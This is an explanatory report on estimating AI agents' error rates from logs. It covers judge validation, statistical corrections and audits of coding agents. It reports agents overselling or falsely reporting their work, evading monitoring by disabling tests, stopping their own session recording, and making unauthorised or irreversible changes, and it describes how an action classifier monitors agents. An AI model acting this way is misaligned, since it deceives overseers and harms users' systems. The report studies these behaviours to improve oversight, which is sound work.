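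Finding the exact step was even harder. The best judge located the first mistake in 27% of the faulty programming runs and 32% of the faulty terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of the faulty runs of each kind, so a human reviewer can at least use a judge's answer to decide where to start reading. Newer models may do better. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model on human-labelled runs that located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose judges. A model of that size could be cheap enough to run on every session, if it works as well on the operator's own logs.

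Because judges differ so much, anyone publishing a rate should state the judge's exact version and include its instructions. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model changes.

### The case for log analysis and its safeguards

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't trust an agent's score without examining its logs, because a score doesn't show how the agent got its result. They tested this on a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers, and found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty or ambiguous. When they excluded these, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs showed that customers could persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

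A model used to judge logs must itself be evaluated. But a model that is a poor agent may still be a competent judge, because looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The evidence supports this for narrow questions, such as whether an agent refused a task, but is weaker for broad ones, such as where a run first went wrong. An operator will probably get better results by asking a judge ten specific questions than by asking it to find anything wrong.

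Critics also point to cost, because a log can run to a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and evaluators may need several readings to refine their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this is still cheaper than running more tests, since an agent processes its context again at every step while a judge reads the log only a few times. That comparison applies to benchmarks, but in an audit of ordinary work the sessions already exist, so the alternative to a judge is a fixed rule or a person.

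A comparison by Kirgis and colleagues shows why people must check the model judges. Two models reviewed the 50 airline tasks for faults, and the team compared the results with its own manual review and an earlier one by researchers at Amazon. The kappa values below follow from the published counts.

| Compared with the manual review | Tasks flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 82% | 0.64 |
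| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 |

The manual review flagged 25 tasks. Both models found nearly all of those, but they also both flagged at least six tasks that the manual review judged sound, so agreement between two models can't replace a human check. The manual review isn't a perfect standard either, since it differed from Amazon's on nine tasks and followed an automated first pass that may have influenced it.

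Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding the purpose of the analysis, because it determines which mistakes matter. An operator who wants to find every database that an agent deleted should minimise misses. Such deletions are rare, so people can easily discard the false alarms. Estimating a base rate takes more care, because misses lower the estimate and false alarms raise it.

The next step is to turn a general question into a written test. Kirgis and colleagues read example logs, note what could be mistaken for the behaviour, and add conditions until the test excludes those cases. Their test for persuasion requires a clear policy, pressure from the customer, and then an action that breaks the policy to give the customer what they asked for. An agent that cancels the wrong booking without any pressure has made an error, but it doesn't count as persuasion.

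People should then check the judge on logs that nobody used in writing the test, and report its precision and the share of real cases it found. Kirgis and colleagues suggest using a balanced set with enough examples of each label. This is efficient, but the judge's precision will look much better on such a set than on ordinary logs, where sessions without an event are far more common and produce most of the false alarms.

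### Failures without an error message or a complaint

Some failures produce no error message or complaint. Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step was correct, so that the final state shows no sign of the problem. In their data, 71% of failed programming runs and 88% of failed terminal runs were silent. The definition covers only the last step, so some of these runs may contain earlier error messages that a rule could find.

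Agents' admissions are not a reliable sign of mistakes either. In the programming runs, the agent's reasoning showed no awareness of its first mistake in 76% of cases. Across all domains, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one in seven runs where nothing was visibly broken. Searching for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would therefore find few silent failures.

Tang and colleagues deliberately excluded silent failures, which affects both the total number of errors they report and the mix. Developers usually protest when an agent breaks an explicit rule, but they may fix a small coding fault themselves without mentioning it. The published shares therefore probably understate coding faults relative to broken rules.

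Which detector can find a silent failure depends on what evidence it leaves.

| Silent failure | Evidence in the log | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the only copy of some results to free disk space | An ordinary deletion command | A rule to flag the deletion, then a judge or person to establish what was lost |
| The agent skips a required check | A missing tool call | A rule, if the check always uses a recognisable command |
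| The agent reports a test that it never ran | A claim with no matching tool call | A judge or person who compares the report with the tool calls |
| The agent misreads an ambiguous request and the user doesn't notice | The request and the result | A person, and sometimes only the user |
| The agent copies a wrong figure from an outside source | None | Someone who checks the figure against another source |

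The first failure in the table comes from a run that Rahman and colleagues describe, in which the agent destroyed weeks of computation but the benchmark scored the task as solved. In another run scored as solved, the agent stopped the process recording its session. No detector can find what happened after the recording stopped, but a rule can flag the truncated log.

An operator can estimate how many silent failures its detectors miss by planting some in the logs. It might copy 100 ordinary logs, edit each copy to remove a required check or add a claim about a test that was never run, and mix the copies with unaltered logs before the judges and reviewers read them. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when real ones are too rare. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the share a detector finds is probably an upper limit on its sensitivity to real errors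 of the same kind.

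## Turning flagged events into a rate

When errors are rare, a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber them, so an operator can't report the share of tool calls flagged as the error rate. Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same problem. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

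### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction needs the detector's sensitivity (the share of real events it flags) and specificity (the share of non-events it leaves unflagged). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding the real events that the detector catches to its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

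Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags events and non-events equally often, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information. The formula applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a call contains an error, so it can't correct a count of several errors per session.

In an invented example, agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 (0.1%) are errors. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.996.

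| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Other calls | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| **All calls** | **483** | **99,517** | **100,000** |

An operator that only counted flags would report a rate of 0.48%, almost five times the true rate. The correction gives (0.00483 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.00083 / 0.826, or 0.1%.

That result depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly. The next table applies the correction to the same 483 flags under different assumptions about the detector.

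| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.996 | 0.10% |
| 0.83 | 0.997 | 0.22% |
| 0.83 | 0.995 | −0.02% |
| 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.12% |
| 0.91 | 0.996 | 0.09% |

Changing the specificity by 0.001 adds or removes about 100 false alarms, as many as there are real errors. The sensitivity can be wrong by much more without greatly changing the estimated error rate.

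Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate is so uncertain mainly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

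A negative corrected rate means the detector flagged fewer cases than its false alarms alone should have produced. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, reports negative values for three of four corrected rates on one dataset, where the specificity was estimated from three labels. Chance can cause this, and so can using a specificity measured on different data. Some analysts replace negative values with zero, which hides the sign that the specificity may be wrong. Measuring the specificity again is safer.

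The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing, because the corrected rate then can never be above zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality gate of a food-ordering agent. The gate passed all 100 conversations in a generated test set, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so the lack of flags was not evidence that these defects were absent.

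### The Claude Code action classifier

The error rates in the invented example come from a real detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones that the user hasn't authorised. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of benign actions. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real dangerous actions.

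Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were benign. If it counted every blocked call as a false alarm, any real errors among them would make its specificity estimate too low. Using that estimate to correct the flagged share of similar calls would give an error rate near zero whatever the true rate was, because the correction would subtract the real errors along with the false alarms.

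The published figure is also too imprecise to measure a rate of 0.1%. A false-positive rate that rounds to 0.4% could be anywhere between 0.35% and 0.45%. In the invented example, that rounding alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. Sampling adds more uncertainty, since 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give a 95% interval of about 0.29% to 0.54%.

The 17% is even less certain. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but 17% of 52 examples is about 9, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The figure may be an average over several runs, because the 6.6% reported for the classifier's first stage doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they provide little evidence about errors that nobody noticed. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000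 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, which is consistent with the earlier concern that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

The detector that misses the fewest events isn't always the best one for measuring a rate. The classifier's first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocks 8.5% of benign ones. It would flag about 8,600 of the invented calls, of which 93 would be agent errors. Even if the operator knew the stage's miss and false-positive rates exactly, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for the two stages together.

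### Labelling calls by hand

When the operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled examples, the uncertainty in both carries over into the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues give this formula, in which F is the flagged share of *n* calls, T is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity measured on *a* labelled events and *b* labelled non-events:

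variance = [F(1 − F)/*n* + T² × Se(1 − Se)/*a* + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*b*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The standard error is the square root of the variance. For an estimated rate of 0.10%, the standard error is 0.08 percentage points with 100,000 calls and labelled sets the size of Anthropic's. The specificity term accounts for almost 90% of the variance, even with 10,000 labelled calls.

People who label 10,000 calls by hand would do better to ignore the detector and count the errors they find. In this example, checking all 483 flags would be an even better use of their time. They would find 83 real errors, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.83 gives an estimate of 100 errors in total.

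| Method | Calls people label | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the flagged share | About 10,050 | 0.08 |
| Count errors in a random sample | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Check every flag and divide by the sensitivity | About 535 | 0.01 |

Checking the flags removes the need to know the specificity, but the result still depends on the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.91, the 83 confirmed errors imply a total of 91 to 119. If the labelled examples were easier to detect than ordinary errors, the true total is higher, and the standard error doesn't account for this. Reading unflagged calls won't help much, because only about one in 5,900 contains an error.

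Tang and colleagues' data allow a correction for false positives but not for missed breakdowns, because the sensitivity of their search is unknown. After correcting for false positives, about 15,000 of the breakdowns they flagged should be real. If the search found 90% of all such breakdowns, the total would be about 16,700, but if it found 70%, the total would be about 21,400.

### Combining human and model labels

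For more common events, an operator can get a better estimate by combining a small hand-checked sample with a model judge's labels for many more sessions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. It takes the judge's flagged share for the unchecked sessions and adjusts it by the judge's average error in the checked ones:

estimate = judge's share in unchecked sessions + (people's share − judge's share in checked sessions)

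Suppose people read 400 sessions chosen at random from 10,000 and find errors in 40, or 10%. The judge flags 32 of these 40 and 20 of the other 360, for a total of 52, or 13% of the sample. It flags 12% of the remaining 9,600 sessions. The estimated error rate is 12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%.

*PPI++* (2023) refines the original method by giving the judge less weight if its labels are poor. It takes the judge's share in the unchecked sessions minus its share in the checked sessions, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds the result to the people's share. A weight of zero leaves the judge out, and a weight of one gives the original method. In this example, the weight that minimises the variance is about 0.57, so the estimate is 10% + 0.57 × (12% − 13%), or 9.4%.

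| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked sample alone | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.7% | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 9.4% | 1.1 |

People working without the judge would have to read about 690 sessions to match what PPI++ achieves with 400. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than the hand-checked sample alone.

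In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction whenever the judge is imperfect and the hand-checked cases are a random sample of the same data. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of cases. The correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless. The intervals from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, were 27 to 30 points wide.

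The correction is the better choice if the share of events in the hand-checked cases differs from the share in ordinary work, as when an operator builds a set with equal numbers of errors and correct calls. In such a set, 50% of calls are errors, but the detector in the tool-call example would flag 41.7% of calls. Prediction-powered inference would add the difference of 8.3 points to the 0.5% of calls flagged in ordinary work and report a rate of 8.8%. The correction would still give the true rate of 0.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

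That requirement isn't always met either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma 3 appeared 33 percentage points less accurate than Qwen 2.5 under one judge, although it was really 5 points more accurate. An operator should therefore measure a detector's error rates separately for each agent model, and for any type of work where those rates might differ.

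Neither method makes rare events easy to measure. Chen and colleagues simulated only true rates of 10% to 90%. In the tool-call example, PPI++ would reduce the variance of a random hand-checked sample by at most 14%, because most flags are false alarms. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when the correction beats the same number of randomly chosen human labels. Even with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the condition is met only if the true rate is above about 1%.

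All these methods assume the human labels are correct. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. A rate based on one reviewer's labels would therefore probably be too low, even if the correction for the judge's mistakes were perfect.

### Intervals for rare events

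The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when there are only a few events. If reviewers find an unsafe state in 2 of 500 sessions, it runs from −0.15% to 0.95%. The Wilson interval, which Tang and colleagues use for their precision, can't go below zero. For an observed share *p* in *n* sessions, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

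For 2 in 500, this gives a range of 0.11% to 1.45%. In the earlier stratified sample, these 500 sessions represented 95,000 sessions without access to live systems. The estimate for that group was 380 unsafe sessions, but the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,400.

If reviewers find no events in *n* sessions, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Finding no events in 1,000 sessions is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If reviewers catch only 70% of events, the limit rises to 0.43%. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to their quality gate, which caught none of 23 defects, and conclude that its sensitivity could be as high as 13%.

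An interval for a corrected rate should also account for the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods assume that sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, and the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a newer interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. In the tool-call example, with labelled sets the size of Anthropic's, it runs from zero to 0.26%.

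### Calls from the same session

These intervals are valid only if each call or session provides independent evidence. Calls from the same session aren't independent, because they share a user, a task and a set of instructions. If the agent misreads the task, many of its calls may be wrong for the same reason.

The design effect shows how much this matters. If each session contributes *m* calls, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike calls from the same session are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than calls from different sessions, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the number of independent calls that would carry the same information.

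For 10,000 calls from 200 sessions, *m* is 50 calls per session. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the sample gives about as much information as 1,700 independent calls. If reviewers found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.18% instead of 0.03%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its 10,000 calls came from. If they came from 200 sessions and ρ was also 0.1, the interval for its false-positive rate would widen to about 0.2% to 0.8%.

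Sessions can also resemble each other. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and found that breakdowns tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project. With an average of 12.6 sessions per project and ρ = 0.1, their sample would be equivalent to about 9,500 independent sessions. The real number may well be lower, because a few projects with many sessions increase the design effect.

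An analyst can use a cluster bootstrap to avoid estimating ρ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one on model judgements of whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The procedure drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the flagged share. It also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of labelled examples, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An operator can do the same by drawing whole sessions, or whole projects if sessions from the same project are alike.

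### What a published rate should state

Readers need enough detail to judge a rate and recalculate it. Fiedler's checklist for model judges includes the correction method, the detector's error rates and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. For agents, readers also need a definition of the event and a description of the logs. The table gives these items for the invented sample of 10,000 sessions.

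| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | Sessions with at least one error, under version 3 of the codebook |
| Coverage | All stored sessions from May, except 600 that users kept out |
| Agents | Model and software versions, with the number of sessions for each |
| Sample | 400 random sessions read by people, the other 9,600 by the judge alone |
| Detector | The judge's exact version and its full instructions |
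| Raw result | The judge flagged 12% of the 9,600 sessions |
| Detector's mistakes | It missed 8 of 40 sessions with errors and flagged 20 of 360 without |
| Human labels | Two reviewers who could not see the judge's answers, with a count of their disagreements |
| Estimate and method | 9.4%, using PPI++ |
| 95% interval | 7.2% to 11.7%, covering chance in both samples but not reviewers' mistakes |
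| Clustering | The 400 sessions came from 391 projects, so the interval treats them as independent |

Reports should give the detector's mistakes as counts, because a sensitivity of 80% is much less certain if it comes from catching 4 of 5 errors than from catching 320 of 400. If the counts are small or the detector is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. In the tool-call example, an operator that had corrected the flagged share without checking the flags could claim only that errors probably occur in fewer than 3 calls per 1,000.

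## What audits of real use have found

Most published audits of agents in ordinary use cover programming, and even there auditors have examined only a tiny part of the work. The main audit of errors, by Tang and colleagues, covers 20,574 sessions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, from a sample of traffic in June 2026. It studies the computing load that agents create, so it gives a sense of the total number of sessions but does not count errors.

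### Errors that users objected to

In sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 breakdowns, or 78 per 100 sessions. The breakdowns came in clusters. A session had a 51.9% chance of containing a breakdown if the previous session in the same project did, and 33.6% if it didn't. If the share of sessions with a breakdown, *p*, stayed roughly constant, then *p* = 0.519*p* + 0.336(1 − *p*), which gives about 41%. Those sessions would then have averaged about two breakdowns each.

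The table shows what went wrong. The percentages are shares of breakdowns, and they add up to more than 100% because one breakdown can belong to several types. The last column converts the overall shares into rates.

| Type of breakdown | All | Editor | Command line | Per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | 30 |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | 21 |
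| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | 18 |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | 14 |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | 9 |
| Doing more than asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | 8 |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | 2 |

Some agents broke constraints in irritating ways, such as repeatedly asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Others broke them in dangerous ways, making unauthorised changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. In a typical misreading of a request, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and got a single page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The developer had left something important out of the request in 44% of misreadings. In a typical false report, the agent said that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the next turn showed that it hadn't.

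Broken constraints make up half of the breakdowns at the command line and a third in the editor, but these shares don't show how often agents break constraints. Per session, the difference is modest, at roughly 34 broken constraints per 100 sessions at the command line and 28 in the editor. Per user turn, the order reverses, with about 2.5 per 100 turns at the command line and 4.3 in the editor. The share is high at the command line partly because developers there complained about faulty code only about 6 times per 100 sessions, compared with 20 in the editor.

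Most breakdowns only wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust. Of the 1,372 that damaged a system, about three-quarters affected the code or the task in hand, for example by breaking a build. Going by the published percentages, 49 affected an outside system. Of these, 34 occurred in the 8,343 command-line sessions (about one per 245 sessions) and 15 in the 12,231 editor sessions (about one per 815). Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents cause more of this damage because they do a wider range of tasks, including deploying software and calling outside services.

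In eleven cases, the damage was hard to reverse. Five affected outside systems and four affected the state of the project. One agent published a software release without the confirmation it needed, and another downgraded essential packages on a system for training models. These cases imply a rate of one session in 1,900, but the true rate could be higher. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval runs from roughly one in 1,000 sessions to one in 3,700. The model that graded the cases could also have made errors. It classified another 1,361 cases as easy to reverse, the next grade down, and if it was wrong about 1% of those, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would more than double.

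### Why pushback is not the same as error

Baumann and colleagues report much higher rates of objection by developers. In the Claude Code sessions of the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. A language model classified messages as pushback if they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

The pushback figure is about nine times the 5.1 breakdowns per 100 turns that Tang and colleagues found at the command line, although the two datasets overlap. One reason is that a developer's three complaints about the same defect can count as three turns with pushback in SWE-chat, whereas Tang and colleagues would normally count them as one breakdown.

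Another reason is that many corrections don't follow an error. A developer who sees a new page for the first time may decide the margins should be narrower, though the request never mentioned margins. Others change their minds or report a failure caused by an unreliable server. Baumann and colleagues find that the most common type of user is an "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal but routinely corrects the agent's output in detail.

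Pushback also doesn't capture errors that users don't notice. The pushback rate was about 46% whether agents wrote almost all the committed code or developers wrote it themselves, so it may reflect how people usually talk to agents as much as the quality of the work.

Interruptions are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent reason:

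| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, don't imply any error by the agent. Even the first reason combines mistakes by the agent with cases where the user forgot to provide information. The list covers only 68% of interruptions.

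Experienced users also interrupt agents more often. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. New users more often approve each action in advance, so they can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users are more likely to let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. They may also give it harder tasks. An operator that used interruptions to measure error could therefore record a rising error rate as its staff became more skilled, even if the agents had become no worse.

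Anthropic finds that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. But Baumann and colleagues find that it asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it. The studies cover different groups of users and may also classify the agent's stops differently.

The amount of discarded code is also an imperfect substitute for an error count. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in a commit, developers discarded 29.8%, and the agents themselves replaced most of the rest. But a developer may ask for two designs and choose one, discarding half the code even though the agent made no mistake. Committed code can also contain errors. Where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, known as vibe coding, 65.0% of their output survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the code was better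 or that developers examined it less closely.

### Errors found without a complaint

The security scan in SWE-chat, which doesn't depend on complaints, at least partly supports the second explanation. The scan flagged problems such as openings for an attacker to run commands. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 of these findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for code developers and agents wrote together and 0.12 for code developers wrote alone.

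The gap is large, but a finding is only a pattern that the scanner flags as dangerous, and nobody has confirmed that an attacker could exploit each one. Differences in commit size may also distort the comparison. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, close to the developers' own rate. If these rates pool all lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, although they came from 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been far larger on average. If some of them consisted mainly of copied libraries or data files, their rate per line would look low for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code.

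In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the Transluce Docent Team (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to look for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the team's own work. The first is overselling, where an agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the evidence in the log supports. The second is evading monitoring, where an agent weakens a review or check without the user's permission, for instance by disabling tests.

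The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. A case qualified as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, so these are not rates of harm. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a planned feature, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and saved the decisions in a file for other agents to follow. The user noticed and the file did little damage, but the case counted as severe because the fabrication was blatant.

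In a milder case, an agent reported that it had verified a new link in a web page's sidebar, although it couldn't see the page without logging in. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance. The judge counted this as overselling, but not as severe.

Tang and colleagues found 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions, ten times the 1.8% of sessions found to contain severe overselling. The results are compatible because the first counts every false report that a developer challenged, while the second counts sessions with a severe case, challenged or not. The 1.8% figure may also undercount severe cases. When refining the judge's instructions, the team that measured it focused on false alarms and had a second model argue against every case marked as severe. This helps remove doubtful cases but doesn't find missed ones.

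Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured errors per opportunity in how agents follow standing instructions, which many developers keep in a project file, often named AGENTS.md. For each instruction whose effects are visible in the code, such as a rule for naming files, the researchers used a language model to write a small program that checks compliance. They ran each program on the commits agents made while its instruction was in force, which gave 18,594 pairs of instruction and commit.

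On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. Small samples explain part of this split, because a quarter of the instructions applied to just one commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86% either every time or never.

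An instruction that agents never follow may itself be at fault, by the FAA's reasoning about callouts that half of all crews omit. The program that tests whether agents follow it may also be wrong. One of the researchers checked 94 of these programs by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. If the same share applies to all the programs that produced a result, mean compliance on the correctly tested instructions could be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

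The known faults bias the result in both directions. Some programs treated an example in the instruction as a requirement and marked compliant commits as violations. Others reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues excluded commits that touched no relevant type of file, which should remove many of these cases but not all.

Their results also leave out much of what developers ask for. For example, the finished files don't show whether an agent obeyed a clear instruction to run a style checker before committing. Of the 6,552 instructions that the researchers' model classified as checkable, only 31% produced any result. Compliance was higher for GitHub Copilot (66.0%) than for Claude Code (52.2%), but each agent worked on different projects under different instructions, so these rates can't be used to rank the agents.

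Agents that run on a schedule may have no user watching. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator showed it was healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The owner caught about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output, and the system's thousands of software tests caught almost none.

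In four of the incidents, a language model turned faulty input into a believable falsehood. In one, an error page got into the material for a daily digest, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other 18 incidents had causes such as a skipped installation step or a program that discarded error messages. Most of these were faults in the software around the model, which an audit of agent errors would record as threats.

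Twenty-two incidents in 55 days is about three a week, but a base rate can't be calculated without the number of job runs. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day, the system had about one incident per 100 runs. If they ran every hour, it had about one per 2,400. The count also excludes undiscovered failures. Wu, who runs the system, classified the failures with help from Claude, so the classification lacks an independent check.

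### Exposure and work outside programming

The broadest data on what agents do come from Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but this figure measures how often agents take such actions, not how often they make mistakes. The sample also contains little from most fields outside programming, with customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounting for at most a few per cent. Anthropic estimates how much harm could follow if actions in these fields went wrong, but not how often they go wrong. The other audits described here also give no error rates for customer service, health care, finance or agents that operate ordinary desktop programs.

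Error rates from programming are a poor guide to error rates in law, medicine or finance. Anthropic observes that a developer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in those other fields may take considerable effort. Users in those fields would probably notice fewer of the agent's errors. An audit that relied on complaints could report a lower error rate for an agent that handles medical records than for one that writes code, even if the medical agent made more mistakes.

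Mistakes may also differ in their consequences. On Anthropic's ten-point scale, where 10 means a mistake could do substantial harm, retrieving patients' records averaged 4.4 and installing fixes on live websites averaged 3.6. Claude assigned these scores, and Anthropic intends them only for comparing kinds of action. Judging by these scores, two agents with the same error rate could pose quite different risks.

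### The rates side by side

The table gathers the main results. Its last column gives the main reason for caution in comparing each row with the others.

| Source | Population and period | Detector | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 12,231 editor sessions, September 2024 to April 2026 | Model searching for breakdowns with complaints | 0.132 breakdowns per user turn | Omits errors without a complaint |
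| Tang and colleagues | 8,343 command-line sessions, same period | Same model | 0.051 breakdowns per user turn | One turn often contains more work than in the editor |
| Tang and colleagues | All 20,574 sessions | Same model, grading severity | Damage that is hard to reverse in at most 1 session in 1,900 | Eleven cases, with uncertain grades |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, to September 2026 | Session records | Interruptions in 4.5% of turns | Measures users' behaviour |
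| Baumann and colleagues | Same sessions | Model | Pushback in 45.7% of turns | Measures users' behaviour |
| Baumann and colleagues | Vibe-coded commits in SWE-chat | Security scanner | 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines | Unconfirmed flaws, counted per line |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions from SWE-chat | Claude Opus 5 | Severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, severe evasion in 1.9% | Omits milder cases |
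| Voria and colleagues | Agents' commits, from a set of 268 projects | Generated programs | Average non-compliance of 40.2% per instruction | Nearly three in ten checked programs were wrong |
| Anthropic | Claude Code users, late 2025 to early 2026 | Session records | Interruptions in 5% of turns (new users) to 9% (experienced users) | Measures users' behaviour |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, same period | Claude | 0.8% apparently irreversible | Measures exposure |
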